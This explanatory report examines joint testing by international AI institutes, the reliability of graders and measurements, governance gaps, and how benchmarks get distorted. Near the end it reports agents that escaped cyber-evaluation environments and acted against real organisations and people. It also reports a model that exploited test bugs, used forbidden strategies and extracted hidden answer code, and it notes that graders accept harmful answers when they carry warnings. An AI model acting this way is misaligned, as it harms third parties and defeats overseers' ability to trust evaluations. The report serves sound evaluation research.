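With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 points either way from the choice of tasks alone. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40 per cent, but a lead of a few points over another language could easily be due to chance. The figures also depend on how the results were counted. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter on Farsi and 60 per cent in France's chapter on French, although both refer to the same runs, possibly because the French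 team left out the answers that graders could not classify.

A pass could also mean that the agent lacked the skill to do harm. Canada's team found that Model B passed more of the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English. The agents started harmful tasks in both languages but finished them less often in Farsi because they failed to use the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The pass rate here combined willingness to do harm with ability to do it, so a developer who improved only the ability would see the score fall.

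In the hacking strand, the testers came closer to separating the effects of their own choices from those of the model. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. They began with the same settings and then each changed different ones. The choice of benchmark made by far the largest difference. In the runs that compared prompts, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the Intercode tasks and about 10 per cent of the Cybench tasks. Its Intercode score was lower, at about 62 per cent, when it was asked to reason in more detail, but prompts had no statistically significant effect overall. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly helped.

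Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, affected only one of the models, but the report is inconsistent about which one. In the statistical analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F did not. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats that version. The detailed results support the statistical analysis, since Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and the highest temperature. An institute that relied on the key findings to choose its settings would have adjusted them for the wrong model.

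The number of attempts mattered more than most of the settings. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 45 tasks, and Model E on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The language results published in February and July each rest on a single run.

Some failures came from the test itself. One Intercode task told the agent to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Missing files, broken connections and similar faults appeared in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

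### Whether the United States took part

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but its part in the other two is harder to establish. The Network's February 2025 account credits it with "input and analysis" in the hacking strand. Vij and colleagues' longer list of participants omits the United States, as does the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

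The United States is also missing from every participant list for the third exercise, including the one in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Japan AISI gives the number of participating countries as ten, one more than the evaluation report lists, but it may have been counting the Network's members. The testers did use American software, CAISI's version of Cybench. The Americans most likely advised on the second exercise and supplied a tool for the third, without running tests or grading answers in either.

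### How far to trust an automated grader

People cannot read 130,000 answers, so any shared method for testing at scale will depend on automated graders. In the second exercise, the automated grader's judgements differed from people's most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases), then Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The rate was 5 per cent or less in the other four languages.

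These averages do not show the errors that matter most. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 400 answers from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. The table below is calculated from the team's counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the grader also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
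| Acceptable answers according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers according to the grader | 89.8% | 97.3% |

For Model 2, the grader and the people agreed on acceptability in about 95 per cent of cases, but the grader missed 19 of the 30 bad answers. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so ten institutes using this grader would all overrate the model.

The grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If this grader's score became a target, a developer could improve the score by training a model to add warnings while still giving the same harmful information.

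Agents were even harder to grade. In the third exercise, one grader disagreed with people in about 23 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 15 to 36 per cent depending on the language. The other disagreed in about 28 per cent, ranging from 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. The graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. A grader can therefore distort comparisons between languages even when every institute uses the same one.

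Human graders are an unreliable standard too. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed substantially on some answers, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A single native speaker graded all the Telugu answers. A Canadian reviewer accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning and the reviewer thought the guidelines allowed such answers. Elsewhere in the same exercise, people rejected answers of this kind, and their rejections counted as evidence that the machine grader was too lenient.

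The reviewers in the second exercise could also see the machine's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often. For the third exercise, Singapore moved the machine's verdicts to a separate sheet.

### How national measurement institutes compare results

National measurement institutes have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Most industrial countries have one, which maintains standards for mass, length, voltage and other quantities. In October 1999, the directors of 38 countries' institutes, including NIST in the United States, signed a mutual recognition arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (the CIPM MRA). They agreed to recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates, provided that each institute kept demonstrating its competence in comparisons with the others.

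In a typical comparison, one institute acts as the pilot and sends an object, such as a one-kilogram weight, round the others. It measures the object before, after and sometimes during the tour to check that it has not changed. Each participant measures the object with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty, without knowing what the others found. If a result looks odd, the pilot may ask that institute to check for numerical errors but does not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. The participants then agree on a reference value, often a weighted average of their results, and publish how far each result deviates from it.

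A common test of agreement is

E = |x − reference| / √(U² + U_ref²)

where x is the institute's result, U is its 95 per cent uncertainty and U_ref is the 95 per cent uncertainty of the reference value. A value of E up to 1 counts as agreement. In this simple form, the formula assumes that the reference value does not depend on the institute's own result.

Suppose an AI safety institute finds that a model refuses 42 per cent of a list of requests, with an uncertainty of 6 points, and the reference value is 50 per cent, with an uncertainty of 4 points. E is then 8 / √(36 + 16), or 1.11, so the two values disagree.

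An institute can game this test by overstating its uncertainty. If the institute had claimed an uncertainty of 12 points instead of 6, E would have been 0.63 and the institute would have passed. Measurement institutes have a reason not to do this, because the uncertainty they claim also appears in the certificates they issue, and customers want it to be small. An AI safety institute has no such customers, so its partners would have to examine how it arrived at its claimed uncertainty.

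The results of November 2024 come closest to allowing such a comparison. If the American GSM8K score is the reference and the published ± values are 95 per cent uncertainties, the British score has an E of 2.05, a clear disagreement. But the Network did not define the ± values, and they are about the size of one standard error on GSM8K's public test set of 1,319 problems. If they are standard errors, the 95 per cent uncertainties would be roughly twice as large and E would fall to 1.02, which is borderline. The verdict therefore depends on what the ± values mean, even for the two institutes whose results needed no correction. Singapore gave no uncertainty for its score.

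Most of the later results also lack uncertainty estimates. Vij and colleagues give none for their acceptability rates. The hacking strand of the third exercise included intervals for its success rates, but a complete estimate would also have to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the translation and the graders. In the Japanese comparison, changing the grader moved Model 1's score by 10 points, more than the sampling error of either score.

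None of the exercises produced a reference value. GSM8K has an answer key, but there is no independent figure for how many problems the model should solve under agreed conditions. If several institutes had run the same test, they could have used the average of their results, as measurement institutes often do. To set a reference value for the safety of answers, they would first have to agree on what counts as safe, perhaps by having a panel of people grade a sample without seeing one another's verdicts.

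Institutes testing a model also can't be as sure as laboratories measuring a weight that they all have the same object. A downloaded model is a fixed file that institutes can share, but they may run it in compressed form or on different hardware, and the Network lists both among the choices that can change a score. Vij and colleagues say that both their models had between 20 and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That fits Gemma 2 27B but not the downloadable versions of Mistral Large, which have about 123 billion, so another laboratory could not be sure which file to test. A closed model, such as Model A in the third exercise, stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can change it between measurements.

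The quantity being measured also needs to be specified. The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 are best understood as measurements of different quantities, performance with plain instructions and performance with carefully prepared ones. If both were treated as measurements of the same quantity, E would be about 9, even with the larger uncertainties.

The three exercises brought the institutes' working methods closer together. By the second, the participants agreed on prompts for the hacking tests in advance, and by the third they had common starting settings, shared instructions for graders and a more careful way of recording uncertainty. They also learned where their methods were weak, and the Network used some of those lessons in the guidance it drew up in 2026. Most of this progress came from dividing the work, with one institute running the tests and others translating, grading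 or analysing.

Dividing the work is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it does not show whether ten institutes would reach the same result independently. After November 2024 the Network published no comparison in which several institutes tested the same model separately and then reported their deviations. It also did not ask any government to accept another institute's result in place of its own, which is the purpose of the measurement institutes' comparisons. The institutes were free to discuss their mistakes because little depended on the outcome. Singapore published its original 89.9 beside the corrected 96.2, but it might have been less willing to do so if a company's licence or a minister's promise had depended on the first figure.

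## What the institutes have agreed to measure alike, and what each still decides alone

The institutes had learned from the joint tests that small choices of method can move a score by several points. In December 2025 they began to write down which of those choices they agreed on. CAISI hosted the members that month in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, and they confirmed the Network's new name. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The UK government cited long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but neither explains why "safety" was dropped. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names, so the Network may have followed its two oldest members. The new name also suits a group whose governments disagree about how safe AI has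 to be but can still agree on how to measure it.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. As UK AISI summarised them, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should match the model's settings to the purpose, check the results for faults, report each evaluation separately, put the main findings in plain language and estimate the uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

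The members left five questions open. Four were what evaluators with little money should do first, how much they should disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The members also disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. That question matters most for thresholds, which would be arbitrary without a risk model. To call 70 per cent on a biology test too high, for example, an institute needs some account of what a person could do with a model that scores 70 but not with one that scores 60.

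American guidance had a large influence on the written rules that followed, although the United States had probably run no tests in the second and third joint exercises. NIST said in February that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft practices for automated benchmark tests, known as NIST AI 800-2. The Network then based its July document on that draft and referred readers to the draft for detail on most subjects.

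The members completed the document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside another large research conference. According to UK AISI, three institutes also published their own answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute explained how to test whole systems in realistic surroundings. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except for material that could help an attacker or spoil a test. France's recommended that evaluators start with light tests and go deeper only where these give a signal.

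### The rules in the July document

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators, the firms and other organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers, and it assumes that evaluators will use existing tests.

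The evaluator should first state the purpose of the work and define exactly what the test is meant to measure. If that quantity has several components, the evaluator should measure them separately. Separate figures for willingness and ability would have clarified the Farsi results of July 2025, in which a model passed more tasks partly because it lacked the skill to do harm. The evaluator should also give reasons for thinking that the chosen tasks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the intended quantity.

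To make results comparable, the members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and the same graders, but prompts and settings need to match only as far as the purpose requires. An evaluator testing which of two prompts suits a model better should hold everything else constant. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, because a badly suited prompt hides ability.

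In the joint test of November 2024, this rule would have covered part of the mathematics discrepancy, because the institutes' programs extracted the final answers differently, which is a matter of scoring. The 9.4-point gap on reading comprehension would have remained, because the rule would have allowed both the plain British instructions and the carefully prepared American ones, and required only that each institute explain the purpose of its choice.

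Capability elicitation means finding the prompts and settings that bring out a model's abilities, and it usually takes many attempts. The members warn evaluators not to report the final score on the same items they used for these attempts, and call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model answers each of 40 questions correctly half the time, whatever the wording of the instructions. An evaluator who tries 20 wordings and reports the best result will, on average, report about 65 per cent. The higher score is due to luck, so the model will average 50 per cent on fresh questions.

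To prevent this, the evaluator should divide the items into three sets that do not overlap. The first set, of two to five items, is for exploring the test by hand. The second, with 70–80 per cent of the items, is for tuning the prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30 per cent are only for the final score, and the evaluator should not look at them until the tuning is finished. The members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items usually matters more.

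The split makes the result more trustworthy but less precise. In the third joint exercise, the pass rate was 46 per cent on 156 tasks, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the institutes had reported on only 20–30 per cent of those tasks, or 31 to 47 tasks, the margin would have grown to between 14 and 18 points. A government could use such a figure to decide whether a model met a threshold only if the model was far above or below it.

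Evaluators should also log everything the model received and produced, the automated grader's judgements, the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact code version and all the settings, including those they tried and discarded. Shared logs allowed the three institutes to find Singapore's error in 2024.

One check looks weak. A company may host a model in compressed or faulty form, so the evaluator should use the exploratory items to confirm that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. But with five items, three correct answers are consistent with a true score anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The check could also make evaluators less independent, because they will presumably look harder for mistakes when their results differ from the developer's.

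Evaluators should report the uncertainty of every result, and the members accept standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. This improves on the 2025 language results, which included no measure of uncertainty. But evaluators still need to name the measure they used, or readers won't know which one it is, as with the unexplained ± signs of November 2024.

The members are no more specific about graders. Evaluators should compare an automated grader with human judgement on a representative sample, but the Network's document sets no maximum rate of disagreement. In the Japanese comparison, a grader missed more than half of the unacceptable answers for one model. An evaluator could report such a result and keep using the grader. The members do acknowledge that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to choose things that a machine can easily score over the things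 they care about. This can make a test drift from its purpose even when no one is trying to game it.

The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. An evaluator who preregisters a test writes down the planned experiments and has them reviewed and approved before work on the model starts. Preregistration would make it harder for an institute to try several defensible prompts and publish only the score it liked best.

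### What the rules do not cover

The document does not explain how to build a test or interpret a result. It also excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, tests of agents, and assessments that require a specialist's judgement. It does not cover propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of how much a model helps a person compared with, for example, an internet search. The February consensus on languages and cultures did not become a rule, although a whole joint exercise had dealt with it.

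Most of what the institutes tested together in 2025 lies outside their common rules. The second exercise mainly examined whether models gave unacceptable answers in ten languages, and the third examined agents. Only the school mathematics and reading questions from 2024 clearly fall within the rules' scope. Two institutes could follow every common rule and still publish opposite verdicts on whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because the rules don't apply to refusals. The institutes plan to address agents next.

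Starting with the easier material is practical, because the members expect new evaluators to begin with automated tests and the methods for testing agents are less settled. But more research alone will not settle how to interpret the results. Ten institutes can agree that a model scored 80 per cent with a margin of 5 points, but whether that score is acceptable depends on how much each government is willing to risk.

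The document sets no threshold and no target for the institutes themselves. News searches for October to December 2026 found one new reference to the Network, in a declaration signed in November, and no performance target shared by its members. The members may have an unpublished one, but outsiders could not hold them to it.

### One result under three legal systems

Suppose three institutes follow the July rules exactly and all report that a new model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, on which specialists average 60 per cent. The consequences for the model would still depend on where its developer wants to sell it.

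The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model to test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

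No test score triggers these measures automatically. The Act does contain a numerical threshold, but it applies to the amount of computation used to train a model. The law presumes that a model above that threshold poses a systemic risk. Officials who wanted to act on the virus result would have to argue that 80 per cent amounts to a serious danger. Good measurement would help them, since the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, a requirement cited in a footnote to the Network's document. Advice on method from institutes in London or Washington can therefore be used in a legal argument in Brussels.

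In Britain, AISI would take the result to the developer and to ministers. It cannot demand a model for testing or order the developer to fix it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers and wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. A company that depends on AISI's goodwill or fears bad publicity may well fix the problem anyway, but one that disagrees with the finding can release the model without fixing it.

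The American institute also works with developers by agreement. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that it commits them to internal evaluations, independent audits and board oversight. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. A White House task force then had 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, so firmer rules may follow.

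The US government has no general rule, but it has acted forcefully in particular cases. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic, a leading American developer, from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A developer in the United States might therefore face no consequence for the virus result, or a much harsher one than in Europe, and could not tell which from the score.

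The American government can also decide whether its partners get to measure anything. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain. According to a senior official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners saw them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, but said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

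News of the reversal came on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted it as a softer American stance on international safety work. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that access would continue, but The Indian Express reports that he also said a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

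NIST had said in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for sound measurement. These aims often go together, since American developers benefit from having one respected method instead of many. They conflict when a good measurement would require giving another country's testers early access to an American model. Without access to the model, an institute can make little use of a common method.

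### Who answers when a tested model does harm

If a model passes a shared test and then does harm, any of several parties could be at fault. The members may have endorsed a poor test. An institute or its contractor may have run a good test badly. The developer may have changed the model afterwards or sold it with weaker safeguards. Or a government may have concluded more from a pass than the test could support.

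Full logs would help an investigator separate some of these explanations. If the logs identify the model version and every setting, the investigator can check whether the developer released the model that was tested and whether the tester made a mistake. Logs are less useful if the test itself was poor. The ten members agreed on the method together, and because they left interpretation out, each can say it never endorsed the conclusion somebody drew from the score. Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands, in his case among officials rather than governments.

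The law does not yet clearly fill the gap. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the leaders of nine countries signed in November 2026, recognises a need for legal frameworks that "clarify responsibilities and accountability" for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This suggests that existing law does not already give clear answers.

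Incidents in 2026 showed how responsibility can be split even before a model is on sale. In several evaluations of hacking ability, models got out of their test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Developers blamed misconfiguration. CNA reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, similarly argued that the incidents mainly reflected engineering failures.

A developer trains the model and decides on its safeguards. A contractor may build the test environment and control its internet connection. The state may set rules for both or leave them to decide. Attributing a break-in to a misconfigured network may well be correct, but it makes the contractor appear to be at fault, although the developer chose the contractor and made the model that exploited the error. The organisation that suffered the break-in had no part in any of these decisions and may have no way of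 finding out who made them.

So far the US government has mostly offered advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which the American institute wrote with two security agencies. It advises developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, including notifying the government.

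In a small number of runs during a cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI in response published a report in August, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

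AISI was open about the incident, and another government body, the National Cyber Security Centre, supported the repairs. But AISI set its own conditions for restarting and announced that it had met them. If ten institutes used a common test that went wrong in the same way, each would presumably investigate itself, and nobody would be responsible for asking why they had all adopted it.

De Zoete's letter suggests that accountability can currently work at the national level. A parliamentary committee could expect the director of AISI to explain why his institute had not tested a model, but no comparable body could ask the Network that question.

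### Common thresholds or national judgement

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called in September 2026 for a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. In October, CNA reports, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set standards for containing advanced models with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents. They argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. Neither proposal, as reported, specifies a test score at which governments should act, and no published proposal for one turned up in searches. Supporters of common thresholds therefore have yet to make part of their case in detail.

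The case for common metrics rests mainly on the fact that models cross borders. To see why this matters, suppose a government thinks a model is dangerous with probability p. The country would lose B if a safe model were blocked and H if a dangerous one were released. The government should block the model if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently if p is greater than B / (B + H).

If one of ten countries is home to the model's developer, that country loses more than the others when the model stays off the market. If any country releases the model, all ten face the danger.

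| Who decides | Cost of blocking a safe model (B) | Cost of releasing a dangerous one (H) | Blocks the model if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's home country | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Each of the other nine, alone | 2 | 90 | 2.2% |
| All ten together | 28 | 900 | 3.0% |

If p is 5 per cent, the home country releases the model, even though each of the others would have blocked it and the ten together would be better off without it. That decision is correct for the home country's own citizens, but it ignores the 810 units of possible harm to everybody else. A common threshold of 3 per cent would correct this.

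The example also shows why the home country might refuse a lower threshold. It would lose more than any other country, and nine-tenths of the protection would go to others. President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and would have to give up the most.

Countries also have reasons other than national advantage to object to common thresholds. They can reasonably disagree about B and H, because they have different industries and weaknesses. For example, a model that can hack is more dangerous to a hospital system with old software than to one with new software. A government also has to justify a ban to its own voters and courts, which is harder if its only justification is a number that other governments helped to choose. In addition, no existing test produces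 p. The institutes would have to agree on how to convert a score of 80 per cent into a probability of harm, and in February they had not even agreed that evaluators need a risk model.

Some politicians seem content to let each country make these decisions itself. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop only that governments evaluating AI should have their own tests. His company builds such tests, but his advice is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which three different tests caught more hazards than one shared test did.

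Each government can set its own threshold for acting on a test result before the test is run. The French institute's paper for the Seoul meeting advises evaluators to establish beforehand which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. A government that published these answers would have set its threshold before it knew which company would fail. Other governments could then see how far their own thresholds differed, which they cannot do while each decides case by case.

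Some members are also trying to align more closely in smaller groups. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026. Under the terms reported in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the two governments will work on standards compatible enough for each to recognise appropriate security practices, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This partly resembles the mutual recognition arrangement among national measurement institutes, but the two governments have not committed to accepting each other's test results.

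The Paris Declaration of 9 November takes a middle position. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and tools. They recognise that the Network can help make results more comparable. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format, though in February the Network's members had been unable to agree on how flexible a report template should be. But "competent national authorities" still establish or recognise the safety standards that developers must meet.

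The Government of the Netherlands lists nine countries as signatories, and only four of them, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, are among the Network's ten members. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting and that the participant list included no official EU representative. The text therefore lacks both the EU, the member with the strongest legal powers over AI models, and the US, the member with most of the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks enforcement power.

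## How developers and AI models distort the tests they are judged by

The institutes' joint tests offered little evidence about gaming, but there is much more from benchmarks, the published tests that developers use to compare their models. Companies advertise their benchmark results, and outsiders have examined several benchmarks closely enough to measure what went wrong. Developers and the models themselves each cause some of the distortion, but much of it comes from mistakes in the tests.

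### Choosing which score to publish

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested several versions of a model in private and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

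If a developer submits several versions of a model and reports only the best score, luck alone can raise that score, as it can when an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best result. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model, and each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, the best score would on average be about 21 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried a milder version of this on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

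LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer who can pick the best of many noisy scores benefits from the noise. The blogger Simon Willison complained that an earlier reply from LMArena had also skipped over this point.

LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this to shrink towards zero as new users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulation, but the size depended on how much they assumed the versions differed. They also report the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both sides have a stake in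 the answer, since Cohere competes with the companies that did most of the private testing and LMArena runs the ranking. The real gain is probably closer to LMArena's figure for a popular model with many votes, and is larger for a model with few.

LMArena promised that if more than ten versions of a model went through private tests in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. This works because the votes used to select a version no longer decide its published score. The reserved questions in the Network's guidance work for the same reason.

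LMArena also defends private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, but the model that scores highest on the Arena may only be the one that suits it best. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the experiment cannot show how much a developer would gain on the Arena, because a language model grades ArenaHard, whereas people vote on the Arena.

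An institute would face the same problem if a company sent it several versions of a model and publicised only the best result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, therefore asks evaluators whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results.

### Answers in the training data, and faults in the test

Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well on the test from memory. This is called contamination, and it can happen even if no one intends to cheat.

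SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it 18 months after its release.

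The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most often, the hidden checks required a detail that the description left out. In one case the checks called a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

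Those 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the test. A model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent, and the leading score was already 80.9 per cent. A contaminated model could score higher because it might remember details the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the checks required but the description omitted, and named the later software release that introduced it.

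OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and two rival models, from Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Google's model could do so when given only a problem's reference number. OpenAI has a stake in how people rank these models, but its finding also counts against its own model. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised any model's score.

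OpenAI had advised developers to move to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but about 30 per cent of the tasks turned out to be faulty. OpenAI's automated review found 200 faulty tasks, and its engineers found 249.

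Some of these faults made a task nearly impossible, while others let an incomplete repair pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent must then include passes on at least a third of the faulty tasks, and those passes are hard to interpret.

Faults in a test can also hide ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a paper with several co-authors from the UK institute, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked a benchmark in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. On average, the 13 models solved 20.8 per cent of all the tasks in every one of five attempts, but 40.0 per cent when the faulty tasks were excluded. A government that used a test with similar faults to look for dangerous abilities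 would underestimate them by about half.

### One model, two set-ups

On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. The two results came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test.

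The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. The scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also tested the model at different reasoning settings.

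| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, differ because of method, not cheating. ARC Prize ran both versions and explained that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both figures for its ranking.

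TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

As with the reading questions in the institutes' first joint exercise, the better figure depends on the purpose. The 62.7 per cent score seriously understates what a capable user could do with Astra, but a ranking that used the 99.9 per cent score would be unfair to any developer whose model ran without such features. If ten governments agreed on this benchmark and a threshold of 80 per cent, but not on the harness, Astra would be below the threshold in some countries and above it in others.

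### Models that cheat

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's ability as a time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test and used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools (METR, 2026). On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

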